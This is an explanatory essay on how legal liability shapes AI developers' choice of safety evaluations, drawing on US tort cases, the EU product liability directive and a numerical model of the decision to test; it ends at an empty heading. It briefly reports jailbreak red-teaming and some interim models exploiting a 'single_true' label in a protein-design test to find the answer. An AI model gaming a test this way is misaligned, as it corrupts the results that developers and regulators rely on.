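# How legal defensibility shapes which safety evaluations AI developers choose to run

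## Safety evaluations, system cards and legal exposure

A safety evaluation tests what harm an AI model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests before and after release and publish some of the results. They largely decide for themselves which dangers to test for, how to test, and what to write down. Judges, regulators and investors may read the results years later, for purposes the researchers did not have in mind. A company that expects such readers might favour tests that look careful to an outsider over tests from which it would learn more about the danger, and it might prefer not to investigate some questions.

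### How developers test a model

The simplest evaluation is a fixed benchmark, in which every model is given the same questions or tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes one with 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk. Each question describes a laboratory scenario and offers four to ten statements about it, and a model gets credit only if it picks all the true statements and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%, while Astra scored about 56%.

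In a dangerous-capability test, the developer picks a score that would worry it and adds safeguards for a model that reaches it. OpenAI set the virology threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra passed that threshold and two of the other three in the same group, so OpenAI treats it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning that it might give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. A company sets such thresholds in its frontier safety framework, its published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

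Red teaming is open-ended testing in which people or models try to make a system fail or cause harm. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces the practice from Cold War conflict simulations through computer security to AI. OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its refusals, show how red teaming differs from a benchmark. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra a fixed set of hostile prompts and counted the share it refused. In another, attacker models derived from red-teaming exercises adapted to Astra's answers over several turns, and Astra succeeded only if it withheld harmful help on every attempt.

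None of this shows what a person could do with the model's help, which is the reason for trials with human users. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spend eight weeks in a real laboratory, attempting five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Four of the 77 people with LLMs finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Trials can be cheaper. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants worked at computers. Ten people from non-science backgrounds answered questions, and 47 from science backgrounds did programming work.

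Developers also continue testing after release, through monitoring. OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour in every external use where Astra operates software tools. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, lists several ways for outsiders to report problems, including "bug bounty" programmes for vulnerabilities in its safeguards.

Developers make most of the choices in a safety evaluation, and those choices can decide the result. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% on the answers it gave and 90% once OpenAI counted its refusals as correct. OpenAI's threshold was 80%. It used the higher figure, which is more cautious because a refusal can hide an ability. Outside testers also take part. SecureBio examined Astra before release, and Anthropic has worked with government institutes in Britain and the United States and with the research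 organisation METR. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that where such work depends on non-public information, developers can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication, usually under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### From model cards to risk reports

System cards began as much shorter documents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, because people were discovering errors only after a system was in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, learned that face recognition products already on the market could not detect her face. A model card would name the developer, the intended uses and the uses to avoid, and would break down test results by groups such as age, sex and skin type. Mitchell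 and colleagues wanted a standard form so that people could compare models, though they did not expect companies to disclose proprietary training methods. They expected people affected by a model to read its card, perhaps "to pursue remedies", so they had a legal use in mind from the start.

The usual document today is the system card, which describes a model, its safeguards and the tests it went through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why the safeguards should be included, because the two products are the same model with different levels of protection and a description of the model alone would not distinguish them. System cards have also become much longer. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a reviewer counted 319 pages in the card for an earlier release. The extra length is not spread evenly across topics, since *AI Transparency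 Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards, found technical categories in more than 90% of them and safety-critical categories often in fewer than half.

Developers also revise their cards after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and six days later expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Either scientific or legal caution could have prompted that sentence, and outsiders cannot tell which from the wording.

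A newer type of document, the risk report, covers more than a single release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers all of the company's models, including those it runs only internally. It describes the company's security, safeguards and test results, and assesses each risk. It rates the risk of sabotage by an AI model "very low but not negligible". Anthropic plans a new report every three to six months. The company wrote that the report may meet some regulatory requirements and that separate documents would handle the rest. One of those is its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, written to comply with SB 53, a California law on transparency about frontier AI, and with other regulation. Anthropic keeps a separate, voluntary framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for what it believes good practice should be.

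### Routes to legal liability

Negligence is the broadest route to liability. A person who sues a developer for negligence must show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused them harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US courts look at statutes, expert opinion and industry customs to decide what counts as reasonable care. Courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Complying with regulation is normally necessary for a defence but not enough. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a criminal uses an AI system to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage, and the developer is at fault partly because it released the system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it.

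Product liability, the law on defective products, combines rules that resemble negligence with strict rules, under which a seller can owe compensation even after taking all due care. It applies only if a court classes the AI system as a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought that software was most commonly not classed as a product unless it formed part of a physical object. Ramakrishnan recounts in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts have since started on the first major batch of injury suits over general-purpose models, and the question remains unsettled. A separate strict rule covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. It might in theory apply to frontier AI, though courts rarely extend it to new activities.

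In Europe, a developer can face legal risk whether or not it tests its product. The law firm CMS, in *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that what a manufacturer learns from red teaming may help make its product "defective" under the Product Liability Directive. But failing to red-team may breach the EU AI Act.

Regulators can fine a company for breaking a rule, such as by leaving out a disclosure that a statute requires, even if no one has been injured. US securities law also lets investors who lost money on a company's shares sue over public statements that were false or misleading on a point that mattered to them. If a company told the public that a model had passed its safety tests while its staff knew the tests were broken, shareholders could base a claim on that statement even if the model never hurt anyone.

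In a US lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyers can usually demand the company's internal records before trial, during discovery. Test records can help either side, because running the usual tests is evidence of care and the results are evidence of what the company knew. If the company knew of a danger and ignored it, a jury may award punitive damages on top of compensation. Skipping tests doesn't reliably protect the company, because courts can treat a seller as having known what reasonable testing would have revealed, as *Operational Agency* (2026) notes.

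### Defensible and informative evaluations

An evaluation is defensible if the developer can readily show its method and result to a court or regulator as proof of care. It is informative if its result is likely to change what the developer believes or does about a danger. Both are matters of degree, and an evaluation can be highly defensible but not very informative, or the reverse.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is both easy to defend in court and relevant to a developer's decision. The researchers registered their design in advance, assigned people to groups at random, and had assessors judge the tasks without knowing who had used an LLM, all of which any expert witness could explain to a jury. OpenAI wrote that further laboratory studies of this kind might change its conclusion that Astra belongs in the "High" category. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and so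 few people finished the core tasks that the data are consistent with LLM users succeeding at anywhere from a quarter of the control group's rate to about 2.6 times that rate. Even so, a study of this kind could change a developer's view in either direction.

When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, the results are defensible but hardly informative. On OpenAI's tests of whether users can override a developer's instructions, Astra scored 99.99%. That is an excellent result to show a regulator, but OpenAI would learn almost nothing if a later model scored 100%. The test is still somewhat useful as an alarm, because a sharp drop in the score would matter.

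In the opposite case, a company might invite three virologists to spend a week trying whatever they like with an unreleased model. One of them gets the model to solve a problem that she had assumed only experienced practitioners could solve, and she writes in her notes that this frightened her. The company may well delay the release because of that note. But the week is poor evidence that the company took care, because it had no protocol, comparison group or score, and another team might not reproduce the finding. If the company releases the model anyway and is sued, her note becomes the plaintiff's strongest evidence.

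OpenAI used to ask models to find the one protein design in a group of five that really binds to its target, without telling them that there was only one. Staff who read the transcripts noticed that some interim model versions had worked this out from a label in the test software that contained the words "single_true". Astra scored zero on the test and its predecessor scored 7.6%, but the leaked hint makes both scores hard to interpret, and an opposing expert could use it to challenge them. OpenAI has retired the test. Staff found the fault in this formal test by reading transcripts informally, which is a good reason not to treat informal work as less valuable.

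### Two claims about the effect of law

The worry that law distorts safety testing combines two claims, that legal exposure changes which tests developers run and that it deters them from looking for problems. Either could be true without the other. A company afraid of lawsuits might run far more tests than before, all using standard methods. Another might leave its programme unchanged except for avoiding one question that its lawyers don't want investigated.

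Legal exposure could plausibly affect which tests developers choose. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a developer that does all the standard red teaming and evaluations is unlikely to be held liable when someone later jailbreaks its model to run a scam, probably even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. On this view, running the standard tests protects the developer whatever the results. There is already a market for testing based on legal requirements. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes a method that uses law and regulation to guide attacks on a model. TechTarget reported that lawyers at the RSAC 2026 security conference told companies to expect regulators and boards to ask for documentation of their testing. This advice does not show that any AI developer changed a test in response.

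Anthropic's two frameworks come a little closer to showing that legal defensibility shapes testing. The compliance framework lists cyber offence and harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses, and the thresholds in the voluntary policy cover neither. But Anthropic also studies cybersecurity outside that policy, so the law may have affected its documentation more than its testing. Better evidence would be an internal message showing that staff chose one method over another because it was easier to defend, or a change in testing after a lawsuit that had no technical explanation. It would also support the claim if a company kept running a benchmark for regulators after its own researchers had stopped learning from it.

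OpenAI's conduct with Astra is partial evidence against this, since it dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them. Developers may also choose standard tests because they are cheap and quick. Such tests also let people compare models, which Mitchell and colleagues wanted from standard reporting in 2018.

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability is likely to discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. This is a prediction based on incentives rather than observed behaviour. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to cyber insurance, where companies and insurers suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and argues that there is no reason to expect AI to be different. The parallel is imperfect because those investigations follow a breach, when a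 lawsuit may already be likely, whereas developers test an unreleased model before it has harmed anyone.

The most direct proof of deterrence would be a record of a company cancelling a proposed test on legal advice. A gap in testing would also count if the danger were well known, the test were cheap, and only its result could be costly to the company. Evidence against deterrence would be developers who look for unwelcome results and publish them. OpenAI did this when it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, a finding that a plaintiff's lawyer could use. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems.

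Published documents provide limited evidence of how legal concerns affect developers' choice of evaluations. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a developer softened or withheld a bad finding, and if nobody ran the test, there is no finding to withhold. When a system card doesn't mention a danger, the reason may be legal caution, but it may just as easily be a lack of time, staff or ideas. Internal records could show which explanation is correct, and in the United States such records tend to become public through lawsuits.

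## When the law treats a developer as knowing about a danger

A company's records matter in court because many liability rules depend on what the company knew. Actual knowledge is what a plaintiff can show people at the company knew, for instance through an email reporting a test result. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a company as knowing because reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by never testing. Constructive knowledge removes much of that protection, though how much depends on the rule and the danger.

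Suppose two companies sell similar chatbots that sometimes recommend a dangerous dose of a common painkiller late in long conversations. The first company never tested long conversations. The second did, found the fault, and released its chatbot without a fix or a warning. One user of each chatbot follows the advice, suffers liver damage and sues. A company that found and fixed the fault would have no injured user, so the relevant comparison for the incentive to test is between the company that didn't test and the one that tested but did nothing about the fault.

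### What an expert manufacturer should know

Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling the dust, forced him to stop. He sued eleven manufacturers for failing to warn him, and died before the trial. The evidence suggested that none of the companies still in the case had ever tested how its products affected insulation workers. They argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968.

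In *Clarence Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, Judge Wisdom (1973), writing for a federal appeals court, held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They must keep up with research in their field, and courts will presume that they know what it has shown. They must also test their products, with an effort "commensurate with the dangers involved", rather than wait for someone else to report a danger. An expert witness had testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and human health appeared before 1935. The court upheld a verdict of about $79,000.

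In their defence, the manufacturers could easily cite a 1945 study of insulation workers in Navy shipyards. The researchers had found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty-five years to appear, so the study had little chance of detecting it. A 1965 study of 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union found signs of asbestosis in almost half of them, and in more than 90% of those with over forty years' experience. Citing the 1945 study didn't protect the manufacturers, partly because the researchers had recommended ventilation and breathing protection anyway.

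The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, put a similar rule into its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability in 1998. A Restatement summarises US state law, and courts often follow it, though it doesn't bind them. Under section 2, comment m, a seller must test a product reasonably before selling it, and the law treats the seller as knowing whatever such testing would have revealed.

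In the painkiller example, a jury applying this rule could readily conclude that a reasonable developer would have found the fault. Medicine doses are an obvious thing to test, pharmacists know the right answers, and asking the questions late in a conversation takes little more work than asking them early. The first company would therefore gain little from not having looked for it.

### Negligence and industry custom

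Both companies could be liable for negligence. The user of the second company's chatbot would have a much easier case, because the company's own report would show what the test found. The user of the first company's chatbot would need an expert to explain what a test should have found.

Judges have no formula for how much testing reasonable care requires. *Avoiding product liability claims*, an article written for manufacturers, traces the prevailing rule to *Nicklaus v. Hughes Tool Co.*, which requires care in proportion to the risk of harm from normal use. The article adds that results depend so heavily on the facts of each case that they are often impossible to reconcile. When the legal standard is this loose, other companies' practices become important evidence.

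In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) expects courts to judge AI developers mainly on whether they used well-established alignment techniques and safety practices. He doesn't expect courts to ask whether building a system with certain features was reasonable, given how little anyone knew about making it safe. He compares this to cases where an SUV driver hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a smaller car. The Noema article on jailbreaks likewise concluded that a developer that runs the standard tests is unlikely to be liable.

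If Weil is right, negligence law gives developers a reason to prefer standard tests. A company gets little legal protection from running an unusual test, since no court would have blamed it for leaving the test out. But if the test reveals a danger, the company has actual knowledge of it, while competitors can still say they never noticed it.

Courts have held companies liable even when they followed the usual practice of their industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges that sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The manufacturers in *Borel* were also held liable, although their whole industry had neglected testing.

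van der Merwe and colleagues also expect more from the courts than Weil does. They argue that judges and juries can decide what adequate care meant in a particular case after the harm has happened, so tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, may adapt to a fast-changing technology better than a regulator's rules can. Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar whom Weil was answering, raises a different difficulty, which is that norms around AI are still forming. If few safety practices are well established, jurors have no settled custom to apply and will have to choose between the parties' experts.

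Weil's prediction is probably right in most cases, because a plaintiff's lawyer will look for a specific, affordable precaution that the defendant left out, and standard precautions are the easiest to name. But *The T.J. Hooper* shows that the precaution need not be customary. Radios were already on sale, and the court could see how they would have helped. Similarly, a plaintiff might point to a test that another AI developer has published and the defendant never ran. It would be far harder to blame the defendant for failing to invent a test.

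### Defects in design and manufacture

Product liability rules apply only if a court treats the AI system as a product, and US courts have not yet settled whether AI systems are products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, where the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That was an early ruling by one trial judge, and the distinction between design and ideas would be hard to apply to the painkiller chatbots, because their design flaw is visible only in what they tell people.

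If a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the user might claim that its design was defective. Bloomberg Law's *Who's Afraid of the Restatement (Third) of Torts?* explains that, under Section 2 of the Restatement, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The second company's records could be very useful to a user making this claim. The test report shows that the company foresaw the risk, and if an engineer proposed a fix, her message may describe the reasonable alternative. The user of the first company's chatbot must find experts to show that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative existed.

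Some courts disregard what the company knew when they decide design claims. They may ask whether a careful manufacturer would have sold the product if it had known everything that came out at trial, or whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer expected. Both approaches treat a company that never tested the same as one that found the fault, except that the second company's records may help prove the fault existed.

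Manufacturing defects come under strict liability. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2025) instructs juries to consider the product's safety, not the manufacturer's conduct, and to ask whether the product differed from its intended design in a way that made it unreasonably dangerous. A developer that accidentally deployed a damaged copy of a model might fall under this rule. It is less clear whether dangerous advice from an undamaged model departs from its "intended design", because developers train a model's behaviour instead of specifying it line by line. Under strict liability, whether for manufacturing defects or abnormally dangerous activities, a company cannot defend itself by showing that it didn't know about the danger, but testing can still help it by preventing injuries.

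Courts can weaken that incentive by making exceptions. In *Medical Device Dangers* (2026), Horvath examines comment k, an exception the American Law Institute adopted in 1965 for valuable products that nobody can make completely safe, such as the rabies vaccine. He found that over the past quarter-century courts have used it aggressively to limit the liability of medical device makers, weakening one of the companies' main incentives to study the risks. A pivotal trial of a complex device takes 57 months and costs $31 million on average, and an unwelcome result can reduce sales even if nobody sues. It is unclear whether courts would extend comment k to AI. Even if they did, developers would still have to warn users, because Judge Wisdom held in *Borel* that the seller of an unavoidably unsafe product must tell users about the danger.

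### Warnings before and after sale

In most states a company must warn of dangers that it knew or should have known about when it sold the product. This allows the state-of-the-art defence, in which the company argues that even the best science of the time could not have revealed the danger. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court allowed Owens-Corning and other asbestos companies to raise this defence. Massachusetts used to presume that a manufacturer knew every risk of its product, even an undiscoverable one. Its highest court gave up that presumption in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), as it later recounted in *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001).

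The defence depends on what experts could have known, so a company can't rely on its own failure to read or test. The first chatbot company would therefore have to explain why no competent developer could have found the bad dosage advice, and it would probably fail. The company that found the fault could have avoided much of this risk with a clear warning, though one buried in a long user agreement might not have been enough.

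A developer that publishes its safety test results can add to the constructive knowledge of its competitors, even if they have tested nothing themselves. If OpenAI describes in a system card how a test exposed a danger, for example, other developers will find it harder to argue later that nobody could have discovered it.

The duty to warn can continue after a sale. Section 10 of the Restatement, which the Massachusetts judges considered in *Lewis*, applies when a seller knows or reasonably should know that a product it has already sold poses a substantial risk. The seller must then warn if a reasonable person in its position would, which depends partly on whether the seller can identify and reach the users. A manufacturer may not know who owns its machine after several resales, but a chatbot company usually has its customers' email addresses and can show a notice at the next login, so it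 would struggle to claim that a warning was impractical.

A company gains a larger legal advantage from not looking for dangers after a sale than before it. According to the Restatement's commentary, most duties to warn after a sale arise when the seller receives new information. Courts have traditionally required continued testing and monitoring of prescription drugs and medical devices, but not of products in general. If the second chatbot company discovers its fault only through monitoring after release, it must consider a warning at once. A company that reads no user conversations may have no such duty until complaints arrive. A plaintiff could argue that AI services are closer to drugs than to ordinary products because their makers can monitor them in use and change them daily, but the Restatement does not settle this.

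### Courts that reject a separate duty to test

Judge Wisdom called the duty to test "well-established", but other judges deny that failing to test is by itself grounds for a lawsuit. A California appeals judge, Reardon (1999), reached that conclusion in *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*, a case about silicone breast implants. Mildred Valentine received hers in 1975, and doctors diagnosed her with lupus, an autoimmune disease, around 1976. After a first trial ended partly in deadlock, nine of the twelve jurors at a second trial thought the company had been negligent in testing or inspecting the implants. Only eight thought this negligence had injured her, one fewer than the law required. The trial judge entered judgment for the company, and the appeals court upheld the judgment.

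Reardon adopted the reasoning of a federal judge in an earlier case, *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle & Co.* The judge reasoned that a company tests to find dangers, and should change the product or warn people once it finds one. A missing test therefore hurts people only if it leads to a bad design, a faulty item, or a missing or inadequate warning. Bexis, who blogs for lawyers defending drug and device companies, agrees, arguing that an omission can't cause an injury until it combines with something that did happen. He also lists rulings from Pennsylvania and South Carolina that reject a separate claim for failure to test.

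Valentine's lawyers argued that long-term tests would have produced information that no scientist had at the time, because some dangers appear only after years. Reardon replied that California law could not make a company liable when the link to the injury was "the unknown outcome of testing that was not done". This was probably fair to the company in this case. By the second trial, more than thirty controlled studies had found no statistically significant risk of this kind of disease from implants, so better tests might well have found nothing. But the same reasoning would also protect a company whose product does cause harm that nobody has studied.

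The courts disagree about claims that rest only on a missing test, but their decisions are otherwise closer than their language suggests. Borel's family recovered money because the manufacturers had failed to warn him, and the missing tests helped show that the manufacturers should have foreseen the danger. Reardon also accepted that a manufacturer has a duty of care in testing, so long as the claim rests on a fault in the design, manufacture or warnings. In *Vassallo*, which involved the same implant manufacturer, the Massachusetts court let the jury consider poor testing as evidence of a design defect, and the plaintiff won.

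### Dangers without an accepted test

Suppose that months of daily conversation with a chatbot make some users' anxiety worse, but nobody, including the developer, has studied the question. An injured user must show that a reasonable developer would have run such a study, that the study would have revealed the danger, and that a resulting change or warning would have prevented her injury. The developer's silence about the risk doesn't prove any of these. Under *Mason v. General Motors* (1986), which makes the second requirement explicit in Massachusetts, a missing test is relevant only if the plaintiff shows that it would have produced useful information.

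The danger was easier to establish with asbestos because the court in *Borel* could infer it from decades of published medical research, without guessing what the manufacturers' own tests would have found. Researchers have published much less about many possible harms from AI, and even a careful study may leave the answer uncertain, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did. An expert witness who had to predict the result of such a trial without any data from it would be easy to challenge on cross-examination.

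The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, whose work Horvath builds on, separates uncertainty that research could remove from uncertainty that it can't. A duty to test would do the most good for the first kind. In court, however, a plaintiff may be unable to prove which kind she faces, because she would need the missing study to do so. The company benefits from that difficulty even if it never intended to.

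Plaintiffs in AI cases may have one advantage over people who sued about implants or asbestos, because an expert could run the missing test during the lawsuit if the developer has kept the exact version of the model. That might work for the dosage fault, where the expert only has to ask the model questions. The developer could object that the expert used methods that didn't exist when the model came out, or left out safeguards that real users had. Retesting would help less with slow psychological harm, because rerunning a model can't recreate several months of a person's life.

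It is easier to show that a developer should have foreseen a general type of harm than a particular weakness in its model. van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a developer usually escapes liability for someone else's misuse of its system if the misuse was unforeseeable. But many AI experts warn of serious misuse, and developers themselves acknowledge it could happen, so they would find it hard to claim ignorance of the risk. A court would still have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen the weakness in its model, and what it should have done about it. Courts in different states may also reach different conclusions, as they have when shooting victims sued gun manufacturers.

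The case for constructive knowledge is stronger when a familiar test would have found the danger than when finding it would have required new research. A developer concerned only with compensation claims would therefore have good reason to run familiar tests but much less reason to do the research.

### Punitive damages and willful blindness

The second chatbot company is at its greatest disadvantage when a jury considers punitive damages. California Civil Code section 3294 allows them if a plaintiff proves by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than ordinary civil claims require, that the defendant acted with oppression, fraud or malice. Malice includes despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety, even if the defendant did not wish to hurt anyone. Releasing a chatbot after reading a report about its dangerous advice could meet that definition,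 but never having thought to test long conversations probably would not.

Ford's own crash tests showed that the Pinto's fuel tank could leak when another vehicle hit the car from behind. Cheap improvements were available, but the company sold the car without them. After a Pinto caught fire in a collision, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld the reduced amount in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). The tests mattered because they helped show that people at Ford knew about the danger when they decided to go ahead. In *Borel*, where the evidence suggested that no manufacturer had tested anything, the jury found no gross negligence, the kind of fault for which Texas allows punitive damages. The jurors gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether the lack of tests helped the manufacturers.

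Who knew about the danger also matters under Section 3294. A corporation can be made to pay punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or approved the misconduct, or knowingly kept on an unfit employee in conscious disregard of others' safety. A warning therefore creates more legal risk for the company if it reaches the chief executive than if it stays in an engineer's notebook. This could discourage staff from passing bad results upward, although the statute alone is not evidence that this happens at any AI company.

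Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a court can treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they had known it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must have believed the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents without telling him about the copying. The Court found that this counted as knowledge.

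The first chatbot company would not be willfully blind merely because it never tested long conversations. It could be if its engineers had already seen several alarming answers and a manager cancelled the test to keep the results out of the company's files. Willful blindness comes mainly from criminal law, and its place in product liability is less certain, but a plaintiff could use the same facts to argue conscious disregard under section 3294. She would need evidence of what the manager believed, such as a message or a witness. Either theory is much harder to prove against a company that never lets its suspicions become that definite.

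A judge can also view a refusal to test unfavorably without any proof of a cover-up. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* describes a case in which a manager at Ingersoll-Rand, a machinery maker, testified that the company had tested no additional safety features on a machine because such testing was a "complete waste of time". The court concluded that Ingersoll-Rand had not done enough about a foreseeable misuse.

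### The European directive

The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes ignorance of a danger less useful to developers. It applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026". The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, still has "after 9 December", which would exclude products released on 9 December itself.

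The European Union has also settled whether software is a product, a question that still divides US courts. Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or a company supplies it through the cloud, and the introductory text includes AI systems as an example. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

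Under the directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm. She does not have to prove that the developer was careless or knew about the danger. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, and one that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Both chatbot companies would probably have to pay for the liver damage. The directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages, so it adds no penalty for the company that knew.

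A manufacturer can use the development-risk defence, the European counterpart of the state-of-the-art defence, if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas in the United States that burden creates difficulties for plaintiffs when nobody ran a test. A developer that never looked for the defect would have to show that looking could not have revealed it. The relevant period can extend beyond release for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to update it. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers may therefore have to keep up with new methods of finding defects. Member states may keep existing laws that deny companies this defence, or introduce new ones for particular types of product.

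The directive also makes it easier for claimants to obtain a company's evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets must be protected. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This could force the second company to hand over its report. The duty covers only evidence that a company already has, so the first company, which never tested and has no report, is still better off under this rule.

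Another presumption reduces that advantage. A court must presume a defect, or its causal link to the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This applies even after the company has disclosed its evidence. Good test results would be an obvious way for the company to rebut the presumption, so a developer without any tests has fewer ways to defend itself. The claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, which may be difficult for harms that nobody has studied.

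The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf) losing a customer's money. The company that sold the agent under its own brand would owe nothing under the directive, but it would have to pay if the agent injured someone.

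People with those other claims must rely on contracts or on national law, which often requires proof of fault, so a company's knowledge can matter again. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

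## The decision to test, worked through with numbers

A developer that tests for a danger has to pay for the test and for fixing any problem it finds. The savings from testing depend partly on how much a court would have made the developer pay if it hadn't tested. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly for chemicals, drugs and used cars.

Suppose a company is about to release an AI model that has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, which would cause $500 million of harm to other people. A test costs $5 million and always finds the flaw, and a repair costs $50 million and removes it completely. These figures are invented. The company cares only about its expected cost, which is the average of the possible costs weighted by how likely they are.

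### A perfect test and a complete repair

If the company doesn't test, the expected harm is 10% of 500, or 50. If it tests, it pays 5 for the test and has a 10% chance of paying 50 for the repair, for an expected total of 10. Testing therefore saves society 40 on average.

Under strict liability the company pays for the harm regardless of what it knew, so its costs are the same as society's and it tests. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, trace this result to two 1992 papers, one by the economist Steven Shavell and one by Shavell and Louis Kaplow. Both found that strict liability leads people to learn as much about the risks they create as society would want, and to take the right amount of care. Weil uses similar reasoning to argue that liability would push AI developers to invest in testing and red teaming, including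 before they use a model widely inside the company.

Now suppose ignorance is a complete excuse. A company that never tested pays nothing when the harm occurs, while testing still costs it 10. So it doesn't test, and other people bear the expected harm of 50.

Real courts are somewhere in between because of constructive knowledge. If q is the probability that an untested flaw leads to full liability, not testing costs the company 50q, and the company tests when q is above 0.2. Courts therefore don't have to be very reliable for the company to test, but the threshold rises quickly with the price of the test. If the test cost 31, the average price of the medical device trials that Horvath described, q would have to exceed 0.72.

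A company can skip a test because the test is expensive or because it doesn't want to know the result. Suppose someone offers to run the test for free. When q is between 0.1 and 0.2, the company accepts, since only the price was stopping it. When q is below 0.1, it refuses, because finding the flaw would force it to choose between paying for a repair and facing certain liability. This refusal is strategic ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something because knowing it would leave one worse off. An outsider who sees only that the company didn't run the test can't tell which reason applied.

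### Ignorance about toxic products

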